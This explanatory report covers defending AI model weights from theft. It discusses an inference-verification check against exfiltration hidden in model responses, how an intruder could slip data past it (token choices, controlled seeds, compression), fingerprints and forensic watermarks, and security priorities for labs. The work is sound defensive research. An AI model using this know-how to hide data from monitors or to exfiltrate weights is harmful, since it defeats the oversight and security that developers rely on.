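In the 2024 post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Adam Karvonen proposed a way to detect weights hidden in a model's responses. A second language model scores each outgoing response and flags those with improbable text. This should catch long strings of numbers, but a skilled attacker could hide data in the choice between equally natural words.

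Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a stricter check that takes advantage of how language models write. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software chooses one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get almost the same response, and can look for tokens that an intruder has changed:

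1. A gateway records each prompt, response and seed.
2. A separate verification server, which has its own trusted copy of the model, selects some of these records at random.
3. It runs each prompt and response through the model in a single pass, which is several times faster than generating the response again.
4. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token with that seed. The security team investigates when too many tokens are unlikely.

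The responses will not match perfectly, because processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Rinberg and colleagues generated 1,000 responses from one of OpenAI's models with the same prompt and seed. At about 5 percent of the points they compared, the responses continued in more than one way. An intruder can hide data at these points without arousing suspicion.

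The check limits how much the intruder can send. Suppose it accepts either of two tokens at 2 percent of positions and only one token everywhere else. A choice between two tokens carries one bit, so the intruder can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average. Without the check, the intruder could choose from the model's whole vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

The measured limit was less strict, but still low. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, for the largest of the four models they tested (30 billion parameters), an intruder could hide stolen weights in less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data without detection. With a terabyte of daily traffic, an intruder who could otherwise have taken a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days, and by then the model might be out of date.

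Compression makes this much less reassuring. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress weights 16-fold to 100-fold if they accept harder decompression. An intruder can send five gigabytes a day, which is 0.5 percent of a terabyte.

| One-terabyte model | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day | 200 days |
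| Compressed 16-fold | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| Compressed 100-fold | 14 minutes | 2 days |

The times in the right-hand column are for an intruder who uses every bit the check allows, which would be difficult in practice. But Rinberg and colleagues based their limit on honest responses to ordinary prompts and did not test it against an attempted theft. They acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more points where several tokens would pass. Their models were also far smaller than the ones a state would most want to steal.

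An alert from this check is harder to interpret than one from a decoy. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1 percent in one place and as 0.01 percent in another. At 0.01 percent, the check would flag at least one token in about 5 percent of honest 500-token responses. At 1 percent, it would do so in about 99 percent of them. At either rate, a company that sends millions of responses a day has to combine evidence from many tokens before it accuses a server, and Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how.

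The defender can check a random sample of responses instead of all of them. If 1 percent of responses contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The intruder must not be able to predict the sample, or they will hide the data in responses that nobody checks. They also must not control the records, the verification server or the seeds. An intruder who controlled the seeds could try about 256 of them until a correctly generated response happened to encode the next eight bits, and the check would find nothing wrong.

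The check also examines only the model's responses, so it misses weights that leave by other routes. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly protected storage system and then needs only the key. At 0.02 bits per token, an intruder could hide a 256-bit key in about 13,000 tokens, or 26 responses of 500 tokens each. A false checkpoint among the backups might catch this thief, because the thief has to choose which stored files to copy.

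## Could marks inside the real weights reveal a theft afterwards?

A hidden mark in a model's real weights can show where a stolen copy came from, but only if the developer can test that copy. Decoy weights may raise an alarm during a theft, while canary weights, which carry a hidden mark, are useful afterwards, for example when an unfamiliar model appears on a public website and behaves suspiciously like the developer's own.

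SP 800-172 uses the term "tainting" for marking data so that a theft can be detected afterwards. The 2025 NIST draft gives the example of adding false email addresses to an internal database. If mail arrives at one of them, the organization knows somebody has taken the database. The draft also suggests hiding data in files so that their owner can recognize them if they turn up in public. Model weights are well suited to hiding data because a large model contains billions of numbers, and small changes to some of them barely affect its behavior.

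The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for any method of verifying a model's identity and distinguishes it from text watermarking, which marks the text a model writes. This section uses narrower terms.

| Mark | What the developer hides | What the developer needs to read it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Secret prompts that draw secret replies | The suspect model's replies | The model derives from the developer's |
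| Watermark | A pattern in the numbers themselves | The suspect model's weights | The model derives from the developer's |
| Forensic watermark | A different pattern in each copy | The suspect model's weights | Which copy leaked |

A developer can also give each copy its own fingerprints, and then trace a leak from replies alone.

### Secret prompts and chance matches

A fingerprint works in four steps:

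1. The developer chooses a set of secret prompts and an unusual reply to each.
2. The developer briefly trains the model to give those replies, mixing in ordinary text so that it doesn't change in other ways.
3. When a suspect model appears, the developer sends it the prompts and counts the matching replies.
4. The developer compares that count with what chance would produce.

If an unrelated model gives each secret reply with probability *q*, and the matches are independent, it gives all *k* of them with probability *q*ᵏ. In the scheme that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, tested, the developer picks each reply at random from three words that are plausible but not among the likeliest. An unrelated model can't do better than guess which of the three the developer picked, so *q* is at most 1/3. The chance of 20 matches out of 20 is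 then at most

(1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.5 billion.

A developer who tested a million unrelated models would have about a 0.03 percent chance of falsely accusing any of them. The calculation assumes independence, which comes from the developer's own random choices, so it holds even if an unrelated model learned from the same data as the developer's model. This assumption is much safer than assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

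A stolen model may lose some fingerprints when the thief trains it further, so the developer shouldn't require every reply to match. Chance would produce at most about 33 matches in 100 replies on average, and the probability of getting 60 or more by chance is below one in a million.

Developers need many fingerprints because each may work only once. Whoever runs the suspect model can see the prompts and block them next time. Earlier methods could manage only a few hundred fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 into a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of quality, enough for more than 1,200 tests of 20 prompts each. Quality depended heavily on the choice of secret replies. With 1,024 fingerprints, the model scored 61.1 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 55.8 when the replies were random words. After further training on other data,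 the model with 1,024 fingerprints still gave 77 percent of its secret replies, and with 8,192 fingerprints it gave more than 60 percent.

### Finding the copy that leaked

Telling 1,000 copies apart takes at least 10 bits, because 9 bits provide only 512 labels. But 10 bits would be a poor choice in practice, because 1,000 of the 1,024 possible labels would be in use, and random noise from an unmarked model would match a copy's label about 98 percent of the time. With 40 bits, a false match would occur about once in a billion times.

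The developer also has to allow for damage to the mark. If each bit has a 3 percent chance of flipping, a 10-bit mark survives intact only 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). Storing each bit five times and taking a majority vote raises this to 99.7 percent but takes 50 bits. Better error-correcting codes give similar protection with fewer extra bits.

To hide a bit in the weights, the developer might choose 10,000 of them and assign each a secret plus or minus sign. For a 1, the developer shifts every chosen weight in the direction of its sign by 6 percent of the weights' standard deviation, and for a 0, in the opposite direction. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and averages the results. The original values mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 1 percent of a standard deviation (1/√10,000), so the 6 percent shift is easy to detect. Someone who doesn't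 know which weights to check, or their signs, sees only numbers that are slightly different.

Thieves who have several copies can compare them and look for differences. Nasery and colleagues address this for fingerprints by giving each one to a random selection of copies, so that thieves who pool a few copies will still have some fingerprints in common. The developer then traces a leak as follows:

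1. Test the suspect model for every fingerprint.
2. For each match, add one point to every copy that carries that fingerprint.
3. Treat the copy with the most points as the likely source.

In a simulation with 2,048 copies, where three thieves pooled theirs, this approach almost always identified at least one of the three if there were more than 2,048 fingerprints. Each copy carried about 24 percent of them, or roughly 500. Without pooling, the leaked copy would score about 500 and an innocent one about 120, so the gap would remain large even if half of the fingerprints disappeared. But the number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the number of pooled copies, so the approach works better against a few dishonest customers than against an intruder who can collect copies from many servers.

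### How compression speeds up a theft

Brown and colleagues study forensic watermarks as one defense against an APT that has taken over a server running a model. As in the output-checking research, the intruder has to smuggle the weights out inside replies to fake customers, so file size matters a great deal. Companies also compress models, but they need the compressed version to run efficiently, whereas a thief can accept one that works only after extensive repairs.

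Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model further to recover lost performance. The table shows scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

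| Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | Compress, then retrain | AQLM, an existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |

The paper describes the 14-fold result as 16-fold compression. The repairs used a billion tokens of text, about 0.014 percent of what the developer had used to train the model. Random weights scored only 25.6 after the same training, so the recovered ability came from the compressed weights.

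MMLU understates the loss, because at 1.15 bits the model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 at 2.26 bits and to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training.

The upper end of the claimed range, 100-fold, has weaker support. Brown and colleagues found that larger models' weights were easier to compress accurately. When they compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, its weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

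They estimate the duration of a theft, in days, as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use 10 percent of the data sent to them. The paper assumes 32-fold compression, and the other columns apply the same formula.

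| What each account receives | Uncompressed | 16-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 375 days | 188 days | 60 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 7.4 days | 3.7 days | 1.2 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 8.9 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 14 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |

Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. At that rate, 32-fold compression would raise a text-only thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. For a thief using text and images, the chance would rise only from 89 to 99.6 percent, because even the uncompressed theft would take 118 days, a short time at such a low detection rate. If the defender had a 1 percent chance of noticing each day, the chance for text and images would rise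 from 31 to 96 percent.

The 10 percent figure is just as important. The output check from Rinberg and colleagues would cut it to less than 0.5 percent, so every text-only theft would take at least 20 times as long.

### Three defenses compared

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights themselves. One was training a model to make its weights harder to compress. This increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10 percent, so a theft that took 7.4 days would take at most 8.1 days.

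Brown and colleagues also examined a moving target defense that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023. The server regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen at different times should not fit together. But a thief can use standard mathematics to convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues demonstrated this for one layer of a model with little computation. Recovering a whole model was much harder, but they still concluded that the defense was insufficient by itself.

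Their forensic watermark, which does not slow a theft, stores 128 bits that record the time and the copy's origin, such as a data center or server. An error-correcting code protects these bits. The developer spreads the encoded bits across randomly chosen weights in one layer and adjusts them to interfere as little as possible with later training. This takes a tenth of a second on one processor, so a server could add a new mark every time it loads the model. The researchers could still recover all 128 bits after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

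Brown and colleagues give good evidence that this defense is "cheap", but much weaker evidence that it is "effective". The fine-tuning used 1.2 million tokens, whereas the thief in the same paper uses a billion, about 800 times as many, to repair a compressed model. They do not report whether the watermark survives their own compression, which a thief would apply first, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

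The margin for further damage may also be small. They report that fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits were wrong after fine-tuning. A code of the type they used, with 64 check bits, is guaranteed to correct only about seven errors in 511 bits, or 1.4 percent.

Putting a different mark in every copy also complicates output checking, because the verification server must use the same marked weights as the server it checks. Otherwise, small differences between the copies will look like tampering.

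### What marks survive

A thief may damage a mark without trying to, by fine-tuning the model, storing its numbers less precisely (quantization), setting unimportant weights to zero (pruning) or combining it with another model (merging). In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) argue that memorized replies often don't survive such changes. They instead train a model to favor words chosen with a secret key whenever it writes in French.

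The preference can be slight because the evidence accumulates over many words. Suppose an ordinary model picks a favored word 50 percent of the time and the marked model picks one 55 percent of the time. The expected difference is one standard deviation over 100 words, which could easily be chance, but ten standard deviations over 10,000 words.

With 1,000 questions per test, Gloaguen and colleagues detected the mark in all 25 ordinary settings they tried, including fine-tuning, quantization and pruning, and in five attempts to defeat it. Average benchmark scores for three models fell by at most one percentage point, although the smallest model dropped from 37 to 31 percent on one benchmark.

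Other recent methods have also done well against ordinary changes. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) generates the weight changes for a fingerprint from a text prompt. The fingerprints still worked after quantization, and most survived fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) includes tests of pruning and merging but acknowledges that they covered a limited range of cases.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) presents a natural fingerprint, which the developer doesn't have to add. It remained almost unchanged in every fine-tuned version of a Llama 2 model and was stable under pruning. But a natural fingerprint is the same in every copy, so it can identify the model but not which copy was leaked.

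*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports the cleanest result, with 57 correct detections out of 57 across three models. None of the three unmarked models triggered a false match, but that is a very small sample. A test that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked models would still clear all three one time in eight.

The same method can survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. If some of those answers are from the marked subject area, the new model could inherit enough of the mark for the developer to detect it. Methods for detecting distillation often depend on this kind of inheritance, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

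Earlier methods of this kind had to make the original model's answers noticeably worse to leave a strong mark. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) reduces that loss of quality by using a stand-in model to predict which words will leave the most detectable trace in a student model. The method gave stronger detection with a small loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and programming, even when the researchers didn't know the student's design.

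If a fingerprint survives distillation, a match is harder to interpret. Anyone with an ordinary customer account can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, so an inherited fingerprint doesn't prove that somebody stole the weights. A forensic watermark in the weights would be stronger evidence, because training on the answers doesn't copy the weights.

Fingerprinting works much less well when the person running the model wants to avoid identification. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) showed that a hostile operator could evade ten recently published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. A state's engineers would probably be at least as determined.

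### If the thief never shows the model

Even a mark that nobody can remove is useless if the developer never gets to test the stolen model. If a state runs the model on its own isolated computers, for its own analysts or hackers, the developer has no replies to compare or weights to inspect.

The chance of tracing a theft is roughly the chance that the developer can test the stolen model multiplied by the chance that the mark survives. Suppose a mark has an 80 percent chance of surviving. If the thief posts the model online, the chance of tracing it is about 80 percent. If a state keeps the model private and the developer has only a 5 percent chance of ever testing it, the chance falls to 4 percent, and a mark that was certain to survive would raise it only to 5 percent.

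A model stolen by a state could still get out, because states leak secrets too. An intelligence agency might obtain a copy, or the state might pass the model to a company that builds a public product on it. But by then the state may have used the model for months, and the developer can't take the weights back.

Marks are more useful when someone leaks a model openly. In 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu" online, and people suspected it came from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch said the leaked version was quantized and watermarked, but did not say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer. A forensic mark would suit this situation well, since the leaked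 model was public and only a few outside organizations had received it before the leak.

Tracing could plausibly deter insiders. An employee who knows that every copy carries a label may hesitate to post one or sell it to a competitor. As with decoys, the developer can announce that the marks exist and keep the details secret. Tracing will deter an employee recruited by a foreign government less, because the employee can expect that government to keep the model hidden.

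A label also shows only which copy was stolen, which doesn't prove who took it. An insider who takes a colleague's copy could make the colleague look guilty, and one who can reach the unmarked master file can avoid the label. When investigators find a match, they should therefore check access records before accusing anyone.

Tracing may be more valuable for closing the leak. If a developer with 1,000 servers suspects a theft sometime in the past year, it has 365,000 server-days to investigate. A watermark that identifies the server and the date it loaded the weights would greatly narrow the search, and might lead to an intruder who is still there. But this works only if the developer still has the logs from that date.

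## Should AI developers invest in these before basic security is in place?

Most of these techniques depend on ordinary security work. Tracing a watermark, for example, requires old logs. A developer should therefore usually put patching, multi-factor login, least privilege, an inventory of machines, network separation and logging in place first. But honeytokens cost little and long-lived credentials cause a lot of trouble, so it makes sense to introduce honeytokens and time-limited access immediately.

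### The two arguments

People who would put hygiene first reason roughly as follows:

1. Most intruders get in through weaknesses that ordinary protections would have closed.
2. The more advanced techniques work badly without those protections. Decoys need staff who answer alerts, rebuilding needs a clean and patched image, and diversity multiplies the upkeep.
3. Money and skilled staff are limited, so work on decoys delays work on the basics.
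4. A developer should therefore finish the basics before spending anything on deception, diversity or non-persistence.

The argument for doing both in parallel begins with a different attacker:

1. A state team that badly wants a developer's weights will probably get in even if the basics are good.
2. Whether it leaves with the weights then depends on whether anyone notices in time.
3. Some ways of noticing cost almost nothing and need very little else to be in place.
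4. No organization ever finishes the basics, so a developer that waits until then will never start.
5. A developer should therefore begin on the cheap techniques now.

Most of the premises behind these conflicting conclusions are compatible. It can be true that most intruders use ordinary weaknesses and that the most dangerous ones don't need to. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches traced 22 percent to stolen credentials and 20 percent to exploited vulnerabilities, which supports the case for putting basic security first. But the review covers breaches of every kind, and some of the vulnerabilities had no patch when attackers used them. The figures are weak evidence about an attacker who wants one company's model weights and can keep trying for a year.

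A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the attacker. If an attacker gets in with probability *p*, and the developer then notices and stops the theft with probability *d*, the chance of theft is *p*(1 − *d*). Suppose better basic security lowers *p* from 40 to 10 percent for criminals, but only from 95 to 80 percent for a state team. Suppose also that decoys raise *d* from 10 to 40 percent against either attacker, if someone responds to every alert.

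| What the developer adds | Chance of theft by criminals | Chance of theft by a state team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 86% |
| Better hygiene | 9% | 72% |
| Decoys, every alert answered | 24% | 57% |
| Decoys, half of alerts answered | 30% | 71% |
| Better hygiene and decoys, every alert answered | 6% | 48% |

These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the 40 percent. With these numbers, hygiene is clearly the better first purchase against criminals. Decoys are better against a state team, but their advantage almost disappears if staff miss half of the alerts. The model also treats hygiene and detection as separate, which overstates the value of decoys. Without an inventory, a company may not know which of its machines are decoys, and without logs, it can't find out what an intruder did after touching one.

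An alert does not slow a theft, so it helps only if the security team has time to respond before the theft is finished. A team that takes half an hour to respond will be too late to stop the 8-minute theft in the earlier example, however good the decoy was, but will have plenty of time if the network tightly limits the rate of outgoing data. That limit should therefore come before any large investment in decoys.

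Hygiene advocates have a good point about the cost of staffing. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five after holidays and sickness. At $200,000 each, that is about $1 million a year. However, ten well-placed honeytokens might produce only a handful of alerts a year, which an engineer already on call could handle. A decoy network with hundreds of machines takes more staff time, because somebody has to maintain it and investigate what touches it.

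### What the Defense Department requires

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program sorts security requirements for contractors into three successive levels. Level 1 has 15 simple requirements, and Level 2 has the 110 in SP 800-171. Level 3, for the most sensitive controlled unclassified information (CUI), adds 24 from the 2021 edition of SP 800-172. The Department of Defense (2024) estimates that only 1 percent of contractors will need Level 3, and judges that the danger of exposing their information justifies the extra cost.

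The regulation makes the hygiene-first order mandatory. A contractor can win a Level 2 contract with a score of 80 percent if it meets certain critical requirements and meets the rest within 180 days, but it has to meet all 110 requirements before it can achieve Level 3.

The choice of requirements for Level 3 supports the same conclusion. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 contains 35 requirements, and eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the online text of the regulation, lists the 24 that the department kept. The 11 it left out include all six requirements on diversity, unpredictability, deception, relocation, refresh and the removal of stored CUI. A random choice of 24 would have had about a 1 in 3,500 chance of leaving out all six, so the omission was almost certainly not an accident.

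NIST also labels each requirement by the strategy it serves. The department left out all five that serve only "cyber resiliency and survivability", the strategy that most directly assumes an intruder will get in. It kept two that serve resiliency and also make a system harder to penetrate. One of these requires a repository of trusted components, so a contractor must maintain a clean source for its systems but doesn't have to refresh anything from it.

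The department's reasons are less clear. Its slides on the subject, the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025), describe the 24 requirements as a defense against APTs but don't explain the selection. Several explanations are plausible:

- **Cost.** NIST itself warns that smaller organizations may find diversity impractical. But cost can't be the whole explanation, since Level 3 requires a security operations center that works 24 hours a day (some staff may be on call), which would cost far more than a few decoys.
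- **Difficulty of assessment.** Assessors must mark each requirement as met or not met. The department filled in the blanks for the requirements it kept, for example by giving an incident response team 24 hours to deploy. It would be much harder to choose one refresh interval for every contractor, or to define an adequate decoy.
- **Doubts about effectiveness.** The department may have thought the evidence too weak.

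The most likely reason seems to be that they are hard to assess, but this is a guess, and it doesn't explain all 11 omissions. The department also left out automated password management for systems that can't use multi-factor login, which is neither exotic nor hard to check. The remaining omissions are two-person authorization of critical operations, enhanced personnel screening, ongoing monitoring for suspicious behavior, and verification that critical components are correct.

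CMMC is therefore good evidence that a government worried about APTs wants the basics first, but it does little to show that deception or rebuilding doesn't work. Level 3 also requires much of what a decoy program would need. Besides the operations center and the response team, contractors must keep an automated inventory, search their systems for hidden intruders, and hire testers to attack them at least once a year. A contractor that has done all this could add decoys fairly cheaply.

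There are no results from CMMC Level 3 to learn from yet. The Department of Defense's acquisition rule (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025, and its second phase began a year later. Contracts could require Level 3 from then on, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025). The department plans to require it in all applicable new contracts only from November 2027.

Revision 3 of SP 800-172 is not part of CMMC either. As of June 2026, the regulation still cited the 2021 edition. *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* advises companies to plan for the new controls before the program adopts them. The department has said it will adopt the new revision of SP 800-171 through formal rulemaking, and it would presumably do the same for SP 800-172.

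The Defense Department's experience also provides an argument against waiting until basic security is complete. A contract clause has required defense contractors to implement SP 800-171 since 2017, but the department mostly relied on contractors' own word that they had complied. When it published the CMMC rule in 2024, it estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment at Level 2, and that assessors would complete only 808 assessments in the first two years. If every organization had to prove that its basics were complete before planting a false password, many would wait a long time needlessly.

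### RAND's five levels

RAND's framework for protecting model weights starts with the attacker. RAND (2024) defines five categories of attacker, with a benchmark security system that should roughly withstand each:

| Security level | Attacker it should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services |
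| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* covers 38 distinct attack methods, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. To estimate which attackers could carry out which attacks, RAND consulted 32 experts, including 14 current staff at leading AI companies. The published scores are rounded averages of informed opinion rather than measured success rates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

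RAND's main recommendations include keeping every copy of the model weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to the weights, and running an insider threat program. RAND does not name decoys, software diversity or scheduled rebuilding in any of its main recommendations.

When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to protect research ideas, they made the five levels cumulative, so a developer can't reach a higher level without the measures from the levels below. This fits the hygiene-first view. But RAND describes the newer framework as descriptive, not prescriptive. It shows what a developer would need to resist a given attacker but doesn't specify which measure to start first. A developer aiming for Level 5 might sensibly order special hardware years in advance, while still fixing its login system. Long preparation times are a good reason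 to start some work early, but they don't apply to simple decoys.

The newer report also suggests that most leading AI developers might already have the measures for the lower levels, because those measures closely match good industry practice. If so, the question of what to do before the basics are in place mainly concerns smaller labs, but the public record gives some reason to doubt that most leading developers have these measures.

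### What has gone wrong at AI developers

Most of the known security failures at AI developers in 2025 and 2026 had ordinary causes.

| Incident | Cause | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database was open to the internet without a password | An inventory and a login |
| xAI, spring 2025 | An employee put an API key in public code | Scanning code for keys, and expiry |
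| OpenAI, November 2025 | An intruder broke into Mixpanel, an outside analytics company | Giving suppliers less data |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key | Fixing the flaw |

The security company Wiz found the DeepSeek database, which contained more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats. A honeytoken among those keys could have revealed a thief who used it, but a password on the database would have been simpler and better. The intruder at OpenAI's supplier copied customers' names and email addresses, and no decoy on OpenAI's own network would have detected this.

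The xAI case is the best argument here for making access expire. The key gave access to private models, including some that xAI had adapted for SpaceX and Tesla data. Another security company, GitGuardian, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later. If every key had expired after 30 days, this one would have stopped working by 1 April, even though nobody acted on the warning.

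None of the four incidents is known to have involved stolen weights. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The first is Meta's Llama, which appeared online in 2023 soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, and the second is Mistral's "miqu". Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders. The leakers presumably had the real file, so a decoy would have been useless, and sharing fewer copies would have helped more.

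These incidents support the hygiene-first argument less strongly than they seem to. Wiz and GitGuardian could find an open database or a published key from the public internet, but they could not have seen a state team inside a developer's network. SecurityWeek points out that an advanced attacker can copy weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never know. A list of publicly known failures will therefore contain many careless mistakes and few successful spies, whatever the true proportions. This bias may make hygiene look more important than it is, and it also obscures how often decoys work.

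### An order for the five techniques

Deception, diversity and non-persistence have very different prerequisites, and a developer can start on each once its own are in place. The two sides can agree on much more if they consider the techniques separately.

| Technique | Effort to start | What must come first | Evidence | Fit with protecting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honeytokens | Hours | Someone who acts on alerts | Real catches and at least one large theft with no reported alert; no detection rate for skilled intruders | Good while an intruder is searching, none once they control a server running the model |
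| 2. Expiring access | Weeks to months | Central login, a list of accounts, a safe emergency route | Sound arithmetic and several thefts that relied on lasting credentials; no count of intrusions prevented | Good for stolen employee accounts, weak for servers that load weights by themselves |
| 3. Rebuilding | Months | Automated builds, patched clean images, logs stored elsewhere | Long dwell times show the opportunity; no trial of the results | Removes footholds but is too slow to stop a fast theft |
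| 4. Decoy networks | Months, then constant upkeep | An inventory, monitoring, trained staff | Controlled experiments with professional attackers; size of effect uncertain | Moderate, if the decoys are near the weights |
| 5. Software diversity | Extra staff for every platform | Good patching on each platform | Strong evidence that separate versions share flaws | Poor for the main cluster, good for a few gateways and keys |

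The ranks show which technique to work on next, not how much each one protects. Expiring access probably prevents more harm than honeytokens and deserves a larger budget. Honeytokens come first because a developer can finish the work this week. If an engineer who costs $150 an hour spends eight hours planting ten tokens and three hours a quarter testing the alarms, the first year costs $3,000.

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. If a theft would do $78 million of damage, the tokens would pay for themselves by lowering the annual chance of theft by 0.004 percentage points. Training cost is a poor measure of the damage, because the developer still has the model after a theft, while the harm to other people could be far greater. But the tokens are so cheap that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing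 the conclusion. A larger danger is the false sense of security that the NCSC warns about, if managers treat the lack of alerts from a few tokens as proof that no attacker is in the network.

The evidence is strongest for ranking software diversity last. Its costs grow with every platform, experiments have repeatedly found shared failures, and identical processors make it impractical where the weights are in use. The order of the middle three is mostly a matter of judgment. Expiring access ranks above rebuilding because an attacker with a stolen password can get back into a rebuilt system, while a short-lived token expires even if nothing is rebuilt. Rebuilding ranks only slightly above decoy networks. Decoy networks have better experimental evidence, but a developer that already automates its servers can add rebuilding at little extra cost and also gets faster patching and recovery. A developer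 with an experienced security team and old servers that it can't easily replace might reasonably rank decoy networks above rebuilding.

If a lab of 20 people still has accounts without multi-factor login, it should fix those first. It should then set up expiring access, followed by honeytokens. Expiring access comes before honeytokens because cloud providers already offer temporary credentials, and because an exposed key is a more likely disaster than a spy searching the lab's storage. The lab can get much of the benefit of rebuilding by using provider-maintained services and replacing its own servers with each software release. It shouldn't run a decoy network or add a second platform for security, because both would take time from the few people who do the patching.

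A developer that expects attacks from the most capable states should already have honeytokens, since they cost little. Its next large investments should be in access that expires and then in regularly rebuilding systems, especially firewalls, remote-access gateways and management servers, where spies have stayed for more than a year. Decoy networks are also more worthwhile for this developer, because it needs a round-the-clock security team anyway and a patient intruder gives the decoys more chances to work. The decoys should be custom-made, since a state team can study any commercial product.

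Diversity would still come last as a general policy, but such a developer should use it early for its outgoing gateways and the key to the stored weights. None of the five techniques reliably stops an intruder who already controls a server running the model, and this developer has the most reason to expect such an intruder. Limits on outgoing data and hardware that protects the weights during use should therefore come before a decoy network.
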